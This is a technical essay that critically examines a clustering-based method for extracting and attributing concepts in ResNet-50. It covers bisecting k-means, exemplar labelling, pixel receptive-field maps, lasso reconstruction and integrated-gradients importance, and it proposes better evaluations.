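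A rule that favours spread-out clusters also favours clusters with outliers. If a cluster has 100 vectors, each at a squared distance of 1 from their centroid, adding one outlier at a distance of 20 from that centroid raises the sum of squares from 100 to 496. The rule is then much more likely to pick this cluster, and the split will probably cut off the outlier, whether it comes from a rare but useful feature or a badly lit photograph.

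Even with the sum of squares, the argument does not show that bisecting is better than flat k-means. If every split removes about the same share of a cluster's sum, splitting the cluster with the largest sum lowers the total most. The rule therefore works toward the same goal as flat k-means, one split at a time, and an ideal flat clustering would divide the 33 clusters between background and beaks in roughly the same way. *Cluster Analysis* warns that k-means and its variations all have difficulty with groups of very different density. It suggests asking for many more clusters than there are natural groups, so that each cluster, though only part of a group, contains points from no other group. The Seoul group's thousands of clusters may well have this effect, but flat k-means could use the same number.

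The strongest argument for the group's reason combines uneven density with the problem of starting points. If 33 of the 1,020 vectors are chosen at random as starting centres, there is about a 51% chance that none of them is a beak. Flat k-means may then give the beaks too few clusters, or leave some of them in clusters with background. Bisecting avoids this problem if an early split separates the beaks and the picking rule then selects their cluster for further splitting.

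It is also unclear how uneven the density is. Kim and colleagues (2024) drew the dense and sparse regions in a diagram, but Kim and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe the corresponding figure as a schematic, not an empirical characterisation of the PFVs. Measuring the distance from each PFV to its tenth-nearest neighbour would be a simple check, but neither paper reports doing this. The weighted sampling should also have removed much of the dense background before the clustering began.

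In 2026, the group justifies the choice by how accurately the centroids can rebuild PFVs, compared with dictionary learning and a sparse autoencoder. Density is no longer its main reason. Neither paper reports results for flat k-means with the same number of clusters, although the 2024 paper mentions k-means among the methods the group used. Any advantage in the reported results could therefore come from using centroids in general, and the repeated splitting may add nothing. Running flat k-means on the same 50,000 PFVs, from several starting points, would show whether the splitting helps in each layer.

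It would also be useful to run the bisecting version several times to see whether it finds the same concepts. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn unstable sets of concepts, but clustering may have the same problem. Different starting centres can lead to different early splits, and so to different centroids, even though every centroid is an average of real PFVs. The group does not report how many concepts reappear across runs.

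### The tree of clusters

Recording the order of the splits gives a tree. The whole sample is at the top, each split adds two branches, and the final clusters are at the ends. The intermediate clusters also have centroids, so the tree contains coarse concepts as well as fine ones. A cluster of animal legs might divide into dog legs and bird legs, and the dog legs might then divide by colour or angle.

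The tree of splits could help with a layer that has 16,384 clusters, because a person could name the first hundred branches and then look inside only the interesting ones. The tree also contains a clustering for every smaller number of clusters $K$. For example, stopping after 99 splits gives 100 clusters. It would be easy to test how the results change with $K$ without clustering the data again.

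Coarse concepts can be easy to misname. In the example with nine vectors, the cluster that contains the beaks and the eyes has its centroid at (9, 4.5), and the nearest vector is 2.7 away. Someone who looked only at the closest examples would see an eye first and might give the whole branch the wrong name. Distance in the tree also doesn't reliably show similarity. In the example with ten values, −1 and 1 are closer to each other than to any other value, but the first split puts them on opposite sides of the tree.

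Kim and colleagues use only the final clusters. Their diagrams connect concepts in different layers, but do not show which concepts within a layer came from the same branch. Because the method does not use the tree, the main reason against refining the clusters with flat k-means does not apply. Refinement moves vectors between branches, so the clusters no longer fit inside one another.

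## How people read a cluster

A centroid at Layer3.2 is a list of 1,024 numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether it represents a head or a patch of grass. Kim and colleagues therefore use the image regions that the nearest PFVs come from to give it a label, such as "bird chest".

Before the clustering method existed, Han and colleagues took a single PFV, found the three nearest PFVs from other images, and inferred its meaning from these neighbours. They named one PFV "fluffy bird head" this way. They presented this approach as a simple way to get a first impression and did not test it formally. The clustering method starts from a centroid instead, so the label should describe a whole group of PFVs.

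### Finding the exemplars

An exemplar is an image region shown to a person to convey what a concept vector represents. The group ranks PFVs by their cosine similarity to the concept vector $v$,

$$\cos(x, v) = \frac{\langle x, v \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} ,$$

where $\langle x, v \rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In 2024 the group took the meaning of a concept from the single best match and used the ten best for a closer look. In the 2026 diagrams, every concept comes with its ten nearest PFVs.

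For each PFV, the group highlights the pixels that produced it. The highlighted patch alone is often hard to recognise, so in 2024 the group also showed some of the surrounding picture. This helps a person see that a brown curve belongs to a dog's leg, but the person may also name something in the surroundings that had no effect on the PFV.

If the researchers did not scale the vectors before clustering, the best exemplars for a concept may lie outside its cluster. For example, k-means splits the vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (10, 9) and (12, 9) into two clusters, with the first two vectors in one and the last two in the other. The first cluster's centroid is (1.5, 1.5), and both its members have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. But (10, 9) and (12, 9) have similarities of 0.999 and 0.99 to the same centroid, so the two best exemplars for the first cluster both belong to the second.

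This does little harm if meaning depends only on direction, because (10, 9) is then a stronger example of the same pattern. If length also matters, the person is naming the wrong group. Even if all PFVs are scaled to length 1, the nearest one could belong to a neighbouring cluster.

A typical Layer4 concept's cluster has only about three members, so if its ten exemplars come from the group's sample, most of them must belong to other clusters.

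Exemplars from outside the cluster are better evidence than its members, because the centroid is the average of the members and so they resemble it whether or not they have anything in common. Three orthogonal vectors of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.58 to their mean, while a fourth vector orthogonal to all three has a similarity of 0. The first three exemplars of a meaningless three-member cluster would therefore probably be its own members. If the fourth to tenth exemplars show the same thing as the first three, the centroid represents something that also occurs in images that did not help to form it.

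### Tracing a vector back to pixels

A PFV's pixel map is called its instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF. "Instance-specific" means the map applies to one photograph. The same position in the same layer has a different iERF in another photograph, because different pixels drive its response there.

The map uses the same shares with which Han and colleagues pass relevance backwards through the network. If position $i$ in the previous layer contributes $\hat{v}_{i \to j}$ to the PFV $v_j$, its share, or sharing ratio, is

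$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat{v}_{i \to j}, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2} .$$

Suppose the PFV is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from one position and (0, 4) from another. The inner products of these contributions with the PFV are 9 and 16. Dividing them by the PFV's squared length, 25, gives shares of 0.36 and 0.64. The shares always add up to 1 because the contributions add up to the PFV.

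A share measures how far a contribution pushes in the PFV's final direction. The same PFV (3, 4) could also be the sum of (4, −3) and (−1, 7). The first is at right angles to (3, 4), so its share is 0 and the second's is 1. But without the first contribution, the PFV would have been (−1, 7), which points 45 degrees away from (3, 4) and might be nearest to a different concept. So a region can be missing from the map and still have affected which concept the PFV resembles.

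To reach the pixels, the method repeats the calculation at every layer and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{iERF}_j = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j} \, \mathrm{iERF}_i .$$

The iERF of an input pixel is the pixel itself. In an example with three pixels, the two positions with shares 0.36 and 0.64 each depend on two pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 each contribute half of the first position's value. Pixel 2 contributes a quarter of the second position's value, and pixel 3 contributes the other three quarters.

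| | Through the first position | Through the second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48 | 0.48 |

A real network needs a few more rules. A convolution adds a constant vector, the bias, which comes from no single position. Han and colleagues divide it among the incoming PFVs in proportion to their lengths. Where a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each channel, the method credits the position that supplied it. Where a block adds its input to its result, the method sums the maps from both routes.

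A subtler problem is that, because of the ReLU, a highlighted pixel may have added nothing to the later response. Suppose a position has the PFV (6, −8), with the 6 coming from the left of a patch and the −8 from the right. The right side gets a share of 0.64. The ReLU then turns the PFV into (6, 0), so only the left side's value reaches the next layer. But the formula uses one map per position, so it still assigns the right side 64% of whatever this position contributes later on.

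### How far to trust the highlighted pixels

Kim and colleagues tested the maps indirectly in 2026. For each of 752 ImageNet pictures, they added up the iERFs of the last layer's positions, weighted by each position's contribution to a class, and compared the resulting map with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. For ResNet-50 at full resolution, the brightest pixel fell on the object, or within 15 pixels of it, in 95.3% of the pictures. About 58% of the positive credit lay on the object.

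They also blacked out 200 random pixels at a time and checked whether the class score fell more when those pixels had higher values in the map. The correlation was only 0.08 for the full-resolution map and 0.14 for a coarser 28×28 map, which was the highest of all the methods they compared. Low correlations are not surprising, since 200 pixels are 0.4% of the picture and removing them hardly changes the score. Still, they are a reason to read the maps as showing roughly which region matters and to ignore fine detail.

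These tests cover whole class maps, not the map of a single PFV in a middle layer, which is what a person sees when naming a concept. The group ran a more direct test on SAE features in a vision transformer, where any position can draw on the whole picture from the first layers. It pasted patches onto a blank image, starting with those ranked highest on the feature's map, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. This generally worked better than ranking patches by where the feature was most active. However, the group calculated those maps with a different technique, so the result is only weak evidence about sharing ratios in ResNet-50.

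In ResNet-50, the iERF also explains the PFV as a whole, while the person wants to know which pixels made it resemble the concept. To find out, one could replace the target with the concept vector $v$ and compute $\langle \hat{v}_{i \to j}, v \rangle / \langle v_j, v \rangle$. For example, if two pixels contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 1 and 0 for a concept along (1, 0), and 0 and 1 for a concept along (0, 1). The iERF gives 0.36 and 0.64 in both cases. The difference is small for exemplars that point in nearly the same direction as the concept vector, and grows as the match gets worse. Showing the cosine similarity beside each exemplar would let the reader judge how much the difference matters.

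### When one exemplar misleads

Kim and colleagues give two examples from Layer3.2 in which the nearest exemplar alone suggests the wrong label. Concept 3,209 is important for recognising a junco, a small bird, but its nearest exemplar is a girl's head. Someone who saw only this picture might call the concept "girl" or "hair". The ten nearest exemplars show the round heads of various things, and a second map shows where the concept occurs in the junco photograph, so they named it "round head".

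The other example is concept 1,838, which contributes to recognising a foxhound. Its nearest exemplar is a folded arm. After looking at all ten exemplars, the group settled on "rounded cone", a shape that a bent arm can share with parts of a dog.

Ten exemplars work better than one because a wrong label has to fit all of them. If 30% of image regions are brown, a single exemplar will be brown by chance 30% of the time, but ten unrelated regions will all be brown only about six times in a million. Using ten exemplars helps much less when the misleading property is common in the data. If 80% of the round heads in ImageNet belonged to animals, ten examples of "round head" would all be animals about 11% of the time, and a person might reasonably write "animal head". Choosing exemplars from different classes, or checking the label on pictures from outside ImageNet, would help.

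Ten matches can still leave a person too much freedom in naming a cluster. Nobody would have listed "rounded cone" as a category in advance, and someone asked to name ten similar-looking patches can usually find a name. The procedure needs to let people answer "nothing in common" and to record how often they do.

The best matches also show only part of how a concept is used. When the group later writes PFVs as weighted sums of concepts, a concept can have a small weight in a PFV that looks nothing like the concept's ten best matches. A label that fits those matches may be wrong for these weaker examples.

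Nobody has labeled most of the clusters. Eight clusters per channel in all sixteen blocks of ResNet-50 would make 120,832 concepts, and naming them at a minute each would take one person about 2,000 hours. The group's diagrams show the five most important concepts per class in each layer and the top three that two classes share. These concepts may well be easier to name than ones picked at random, so we can't estimate from the named examples what fraction of the clusters is readable.

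### The grasshopper comparison

Neither of the group's papers on the clustering method includes a study with human raters. The closest is a comparison of clusters and SAE features for one ImageNet class, the grasshopper. For each method, the group showed the nearest exemplars of the three concepts ranked most important for the class. The exemplars for the clusters showed recognisable things, such as antennae, eyes and body parts. The group found the SAE features harder to name.

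In 2024, Kim and colleagues used this comparison, made at Layer4.0, to defend clustering in the later layers. The SAE did better there on their test of how concepts affect predictions, but they wrote that its concepts seemed "less persuasive". By 2026 they were more cautious, calling the comparison an illustrative sanity check and writing that it was not their main criterion for choosing clustering.

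The more cautious description is right. Six concepts from one of 1,000 classes are very little evidence, and the people judging the pictures had developed one of the two methods and knew which method each picture came from.

The group used nearest neighbours as exemplars for both methods, which kept the procedure the same but may also have put the SAE at a disadvantage. Centroids tend to have PFVs close to them, but a PFV that strongly contains one SAE feature can point in quite a different direction if it contains others too. For example, if "antenna" and "green" are at right angles and a PFV contains equal amounts of both, its cosine similarity to each is only 0.71. Researchers normally illustrate an SAE feature with the images in which the encoder gives it the highest activation.

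### K-means directions against single neurons

Klindt and colleagues found their readable directions with k-means, so their work is evidence for clustering in general, though with a different kind of activation vector. They score each direction automatically by taking the five images that match it best and averaging the similarity between each pair. They measure similarity by comparing the two images' internal features in another image classifier.

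Klindt and colleagues checked the score against human judgments from a 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, which cost $12,000. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues gave the same task to a program that picked the image most similar to the strong examples. In the first two stages of ResNet-50, its choices matched people's fairly well, with agreement of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later stages, so they used only the first stage for the rest of their work on the network.

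They compared the 256 channels with k-means centroids in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The centroids scored higher than the channels, and the number of centroids (128, 256 or 512) made no difference. The centroids also scored higher than a sparse autoencoder, with a mean of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the autoencoder's best setting. The units are arbitrary, so these scores show which method did better but not whether a person would notice the difference.

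They also moved in small steps from one centroid to another and scored the directions in between. The scores dropped sharply between the centroids, which is evidence that centroids are better than arbitrary mixtures of the same activations. The Seoul group could easily repeat this check with PFVs.

Other results limit what we can conclude about the Seoul group's method. The advantage over single channels was largest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average colour, and smallest when they measured it by whether the images shared a class. At this early stage, the clusters may be readable mainly because they sort pictures by colour. The vectors were also averages over the whole grid, so the experiment did not test whether people can interpret a PFV from one position.

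The centroids also scored higher than the channels in networks that had never been trained. This is probably because activations close to the same centroid are close to one another, whereas two images can strongly activate the same channel and differ in the other 255. Similar activations tend to come from similar pictures, even in a network with random weights. A high score therefore shows that the top images look alike, which is useful to a person reading them, but it does not show that the network learned the feature.

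### Telling real clusters from decoys

A 2026 experiment applied similar repeated splitting to activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, recorded as it processed 50,000 documents. The mean was subtracted from each activation vector, and the result was scaled to length 1. Flat k-means divided a million of these vectors into 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting each cluster in two produced 2,048.

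The readability test used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. In each of 500 trials per setting, the judge saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one drawn from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. It had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for the features of an SAE trained on the same layer.

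The author points out that the comparison was uneven. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so its 20 best were the top 0.01%. Even with 2,048 clusters, each had about 5,000 candidates. The SAE had 65,536 features and only about 39 candidates for each, so the 20 best were about half of them. Weak examples of an SAE feature are often hard to interpret, which could explain much of the gap.

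In this comparison, the vision clusters are closer to the SAE's position because the group's sample contains far too few PFVs from a Layer4 cluster to select only excellent examples. The language result is therefore not a good reason to expect 97% for ResNet-50.

A decoy test can also miss serious faults in a clustering. The judge did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048, so the test hardly distinguishes coarse concepts from fine ones. One split of a cluster of verbs left "is", "was" and "are" on both sides. Both halves would still look much more uniform than a random mixture, so both could pass the test even though the split means little. Decoys from the neighbouring branch of the tree would make the test much harder, because the judge would have to tell the two halves apart.

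### A test for the vision clusters

A proper test on ResNet-50 could reuse most of the design of these experiments. The exemplars should come from ImageNet's training images, since the clusters were formed from the validation images. With 100,000 training images, Layer4 would supply 4.9 million PFVs, or about 300 per cluster, so the ten best in each cluster would be its top 3%. The test should draw concepts at random from each layer instead of taking the most important ones.

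For each concept, a person would see nine exemplars with their pixels highlighted, then choose which of two new regions belongs with them. In the easy version, the wrong answer comes from a random cluster. In the hard version, it comes from the most similar cluster, and the right answer is a weaker match, perhaps the hundredth best instead of the tenth. Klindt and colleagues found that their program's accuracy fell for both neurons and centroids as the activations went from extreme towards average. A label that works only for the top few exemplars would also fail on weaker matches.

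The comparison should include flat k-means, single channels, SAE features and PFVs picked at random. Every method should use the same pool of images, and the SAE's exemplars should be chosen by activation. Han and colleagues were able to name a single PFV from its neighbours without any clustering, so readable exemplars may be easy to find almost anywhere in the layer. If people do as well with a random PFV as with a centroid, the averaging has not made the concepts easier to recognise. The clusters might still be a useful summary of the layer, but that would need a different argument.

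A separate test should check the labels by having one person name a concept after seeing ten exemplars, and another use only that name to decide which new regions belong to it. "Eye" would probably pass, but "rounded cone" might not, because two people could imagine quite different shapes. Running the test with and without the surrounding picture would show whether people are naming the highlighted pixels or the scene around them.

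Two hundred concepts per method, with one answer for each, would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 97% and 79%, because the standard error at 80% accuracy is about three percentage points. Detecting smaller differences between layers would require more concepts. An AI judge that can look at images could answer for the additional concepts, once its answers on the first 200 had been compared with people's.

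## Rewriting activations as sums of concepts

To measure how much of each labeled concept a photograph contains, Kim and colleagues write every PFV in the photograph as a weighted sum of centroids. The PFV at a position on a bird's head, for example, might become half "beak" plus half "eye". The rest of the network can then run on these sums instead of the original PFVs, so they can change a weight and see how the output changes.

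### Finding the weights

Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are a layer's $k$ concept vectors. Each PFV is then

$$x = Vu + \epsilon ,$$

where $u$ lists the coefficients, one per concept, and $\epsilon$ is the residual, the part that the sum misses. Many different lists $u$ fit the same PFV, and the group chooses between them with lasso, a regression method that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Vu \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |u_j| .$$

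The first term is half the squared error, and the second is the kind of penalty that dictionary learning uses to keep most coefficients at zero.

The earlier example with nine vectors ended with three centroids: background (1.5, 1.5), beak (9, 1) and eye (9, 8). Suppose a new PFV is (9, 4.5). Half the beak plus half the eye gives this vector, with coefficients that sum to 1. But 0.5625 of the beak plus 2.625 of the background also gives it, with coefficients that sum to 3.19. Neither sum has any error, so even a small penalty is enough to select the beak and the eye.

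Lasso allows a little error to keep the coefficients small, so each coefficient is close to one half but not equal to it. In 2024 the group used the Lasso LARS algorithm, which starts with a penalty so large that every coefficient is zero and adds concepts as the penalty falls. In the example, the eye is added when $\lambda$ drops below 117 and the beak when it drops below about 35, while the background is never added.

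| $\lambda$ | Background | Beak | Eye | Rebuilt vector | Relative error | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | (4.78, 4.25) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.52 | (7.89, 4.5) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | (8.89, 4.5) | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The last two columns show the measures Kim and colleagues used in 2026 to compare clustering with competing methods. The relative reconstruction error is $\lVert \epsilon \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, the length of the residual divided by the length of the PFV. The sparsity ratio is $1 - \lVert u \rVert_0 / k$, where $\lVert u \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. A higher ratio means fewer concepts are used.

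Neither number is informative without the other, since an all-zero answer is useless but has a perfect sparsity ratio. $\lambda$ sets how much error the group accepts for a shorter list of concepts. Neither paper reports its value, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess it.

The sparsity ratio also has a high floor of 0.875, because lasso never needs more than $C$ concepts for a layer with $C$ channels, and the layer has $8C$ concepts. The reported ratios are well above this. At Layer3.2, for instance, the ratio is 0.9967, which means that a PFV uses about 27 of the 8,192 concepts. A person would still have to read about 27 labels for one position in one photograph.

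Lasso's relative error cannot exceed 1, because it can always set every coefficient to zero, which gives an error of exactly 1. In the 2026 comparison, the sparse autoencoder's coefficients came from its own encoder, so its error could exceed 1. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from how the group found the coefficients rather than from the concept vectors.

### The penalty on short centroids

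The penalty applies to coefficients, so adding a given length to the sum incurs a larger penalty with a short centroid than with a long one. In the example, the background centroid has length 2.1 and the eye centroid has length 12.0. Adding one unit of length takes a coefficient of 0.47 for the background but only 0.08 for the eye, so the penalty is nearly six times as large for the background.

This explains most of the preference for the beak and the eye. If every centroid is first rescaled to length 1, the coefficients sum to 10.55 for beak and eye and 10.66 for beak and background. The sum for beak and eye is still smaller, but by 1% instead of a factor of three.

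A centroid can be short because the cluster's members are all short, as with a faint pattern, or because they point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. For example, three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a mean of length 0.58. Avoiding centroids shortened by cancellation is probably helpful, since a cluster whose members point in different directions makes a poor concept. Avoiding those that represent faint patterns is harder to defend, because a faint pattern may matter to the network, and lasso will tend to describe it with parts of stronger ones. Neither paper mentions rescaling the centroids before this step.

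When several concept vectors are nearly identical, lasso tends to pick one and leave out the others. Repeated splitting can produce such near-duplicates, so "dog leg" might have a large coefficient at one position and zero at the next, where lasso has picked a near-duplicate instead. Coefficients can also be negative. A PFV with a coefficient of −0.4 for "red" points partly away from the red centroid, and pictures of red things don't show what that looks like.

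### Importance for a class

A concept can help rebuild a PFV without affecting the network's answer. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass, where "grass" may account for much of the activation but play little part in the answer "St Bernard". They therefore measure importance separately, by feeding the rebuilt activation into the remaining layers and determining how the output depends on each coefficient.

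The obvious measure of a coefficient's contribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the coefficient changes slightly, but it misses contributions when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it attributes nothing to $x$, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

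Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives the correct credit of 1.

For concepts, the baseline is a layer in which every coefficient is zero. All the coefficients then grow together until they reach their actual values. If $U$ holds the coefficients at every position of the layer and $y_c$ is the output for class $c$, the importance of concept $j$ is

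$$I_j = \sum_p u_{pj} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial u_{pj}}(\alpha U)\, d\alpha ,$$

where the gradient is the one at the scaled coefficients $\alpha U$. The sum over positions $p$ combines, for example, all the places where "red" occurs in the photograph. In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points. Fel and colleagues use 30, and Sundararajan and colleagues find 20 to 300 enough in most cases.

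The importances of all the concepts add up to the difference between the output for the rebuilt activation and the output for the all-zero layer. This property, called completeness, gives a simple check on the calculation. Read literally, the formulas in both of the Seoul group's papers multiply each gradient by an extra $\alpha$, so the importances would no longer add up to this difference. In a linear layer, the extra $\alpha$ only halves every importance and doesn't change the ranking, but in earlier layers it could change the ranking.

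The group also changed the output it explains, from the class's probability in 2024 to its logit in 2026. A class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. If "junco" and "house finch" are the only two classes and both have a logit of 5, each has a probability of 0.5. If a concept lowers the "house finch" logit to 3, the probability of "junco" rises to 0.88, so the concept counts as important for "junco" even though the "junco" logit has not changed. Rankings from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable.

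Completeness doesn't determine how to divide credit between concepts that work together. Suppose the score for "junco" is the smaller of two coefficients, 1 for "round head" and 3 for "grey back". Along the straight line, the coefficient for "round head" is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives "round head" all the credit, even though deleting either concept brings the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for this function Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, would give each concept half the credit. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

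They prefer the straight line because it treats inputs with the same role and value identically. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they supply other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. These are good reasons to expect consistent attributions, but experiments are needed to test whether the ranking predicts what happens when someone removes a concept.

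### Inserting and deleting concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted such an experiment from earlier work on pixels, and the Seoul group used it in 2024. For one photograph and one layer, it goes as follows:

1. Write the PFVs as sums of concepts and rank the concepts by importance for the class.
2. For deletion, set the most important concept's coefficients to zero at every position, run the remaining layers, and record the output.
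3. Delete the second concept as well, then the third, and continue until none is left.
4. For insertion, start with every coefficient at zero and restore the concepts in the same order, recording the output each time.
5. Plot both curves and measure the area under each.

A good ranking makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early. Suppose three concepts contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a total score of 1. With the largest contribution first, insertion gives 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, with an area of 0.67 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Deletion gives 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.33. In the reverse order, the two areas swap. The group subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.33 for the right order and −0.33 for the reverse.

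Fel and colleagues prove that integrated gradients produces the best possible order in the penultimate layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and they stress that the proof holds only there. The Seoul group takes its PFVs from before the ReLU, so strictly the proof doesn't cover even Layer4.2, the last block. Fel and colleagues also define a third measure, concept μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts and correlates the resulting drop in the output with each set's summed importance.

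In 2024 Kim and colleagues used the difference between the areas to compare clustering with dictionary learning and a sparse autoencoder, and clustering did best in most layers. This difference depends on both the accuracy of a method's reconstruction and the quality of its ranking. If the reconstruction keeps only half of the original score, both curves are half as high and so is the difference between them, even if the ranking is perfect. The difference is a reasonable measure of the whole procedure, but it doesn't separate the effects of reconstruction and ranking.

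### Links between layers

To find how "red" in one layer contributes to "bird chest" in a later one, the group replaces the class with a concept in the later layer. It runs only the part of the network between the two layers, so nothing outside that range affects the result. The group has proposed two ways to measure the amount of "bird chest" in the output.

The 2024 score, Generalized Integrated Gradients or GIG, uses projection. At each position $i$ of the later layer, it takes the inner product of the computed PFV $w_i$ with the target concept vector, scaled to length 1. It adds these up over all positions,

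$$P_t = \sum_i \langle w_i, \bar{v}_t \rangle ,$$

and uses integrated gradients to divide $P_t$ among the coefficients of the earlier layer. A class fits the same formula, as a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else.

The 2026 score, Interlayer Concept Attribution or ICAT, divides a different quantity:

$$S_t = \sum_i u_{it} \cos(w_i, v_t) .$$

Here $u_{it}$ is the target concept's coefficient at position $i$, from the lasso decomposition of the later layer. Positions where the target is absent have a coefficient of zero, so they drop out.

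The weighting prevents many small projections from outweighing a large one, as they could in the 2024 score. Suppose a beak occupies one of the 49 positions in Layer4 and has a projection of 8 onto a direction, while the other 48 positions each have a projection of 0.5. Those 48 projections add up to 24, so three quarters of the 2024 score would come from positions with no beak, whereas the 2026 score would count only the beak.

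The change to cosine is more debatable. Kim and colleagues chose it because it ignores length, which they regard as a distortion. But a link can have the opposite sign under cosine from the one it has under projection. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and the PFV is (4, 0). If an earlier concept adds (2, 3), the PFV becomes (6, 3). The projection rises from 4 to 6, so the earlier concept counts as supporting the target, but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.89, so under cosine it counts as working against it.

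Cosine also works poorly with integrated gradients. In a ReLU network without constant terms, scaling all the coefficients by the same factor changes the output's length but not its direction. The cosine would then be constant along the line from the baseline, so the contributions would add up to zero however well the output matched the target. ResNet-50 has constant terms, so this doesn't happen exactly. But the sum of a concept's incoming links depends partly on those terms, so it is safer to compare links with one another than to read each as a share of the target.

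### Testing the links

Both papers test the links with insertion and deletion between layers. The group ranks the earlier layer's concepts by their contribution to one target concept, removes or restores them in that order, and records how strongly the target appears in the later layer. It scores only the best-matching position, because a concept such as a dog's nose may fill one or two positions, and an average over the whole grid would hide the change. It then divides this score by its value before any editing, so deletion starts at 1.

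In 2024 the group ran this test on 20 validation images, for the five most important target concepts, between successive blocks from Layer1.2 to Layer4.2. They measured the largest projection onto the target. For every pair of layers, deleting concepts in GIG's order reduced this projection much faster than deleting them in random order, and inserting them in GIG's order raised it much faster.

Random order is a weak baseline that almost any sensible ranking would beat. With about 27 concepts per PFV and 196 positions, a typical photograph can contain at most about 5,300 of the 8,192 concepts at Layer3.2. If the random order covered the full set, at least a third of its steps changed nothing.

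The 2026 test was harder. It used 100 images, the largest cosine with the target, and the same sequence of blocks. It compared integrated gradients with four other ways of assigning credit: gradient times input, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP. Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall under deletion and the fastest rise under insertion. This is fair evidence for using integrated gradients to rank links, but it doesn't show whether the 2026 score is better than the 2024 one, because each paper tested its links with the same kind of measure it had used to define them.

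In both tests, the insertion curve sometimes rose above 1, meaning that a subset of the concepts produced more of the target than the full set did. This happens because some concepts contribute negatively to the target. If three concepts contribute 5, 3 and −2 to a projection, the full value is 6. Inserting them in order gives 5, then 8, then 6, or 0.83, 1.33 and 1 after division by 6. The curve peaks once all the positive contributions are included and returns to 1 when the negative ones are added.

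### The tiger cat and the boxer

Kim and colleagues (2026) used the links to explain why ResNet-50 classified the tiger cat, a striped domestic cat, as a boxer dog. They drew the most important concepts in the top three layers of their graph and traced two routes to the output.

One route starts in the lower half of the picture. Concepts that the group named "striped feline face", "striped feline legs" and "striped cat face" feed into "striped feline", which supports both "tiger cat" and "tiger". These two classes differ only in how strongly that concept supports them. The other route starts in the upper half, where boxer-like features activate a chain of dog concepts that ends at "boxer". On this account, the network detected good evidence for a cat, but the evidence for a dog outweighed it.

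That is more useful than a heat map of the picture, which could show that the upper half mattered but not that it looked like a boxer to the network. In a second example, an attacker had very slightly altered the pixels in a photograph of a border collie to make the network classify it as a sea slug. The graph shows a "black-white stripe" concept, normally associated with the dog's fur, combining with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to produce "sea slug" in a higher layer.

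The group selected these two pictures, and the explanations depend on its own labels. In the cat example, if the boxer route caused the error, deleting its concepts should change the answer to "tiger cat", but the paper doesn't report trying this.

### Editing the reconstruction

All these tests edit the reconstruction $Vu$, but the network computed its actual answer from $x$, which includes the residual. The residual can be large. At Layer3.2 the relative error is 0.69, so the residual has nearly half the squared length of the original PFV.

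The example with $\lambda = 40$ shows how this can mislead. Lasso rebuilt (9, 4.5) as 0.53 of the eye, or (4.78, 4.25). Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on when the first channel exceeds 5. It is on for the original PFV but off for the reconstruction, and it stays off when the eye is deleted from the reconstruction, so the test shows no effect. But subtracting the same (4.78, 4.25) from the original PFV leaves (4.22, 0.25), which switches the unit off, so the eye did matter to the original computation.

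The edited activations are also unlike anything the network normally receives. Early in an insertion test, a layer contains one or two concepts and zeros everywhere else. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that when a test alters pixels, the score may drop simply because the network has never processed such an input. The score can drop for the same reason when most of a layer's concepts are missing.

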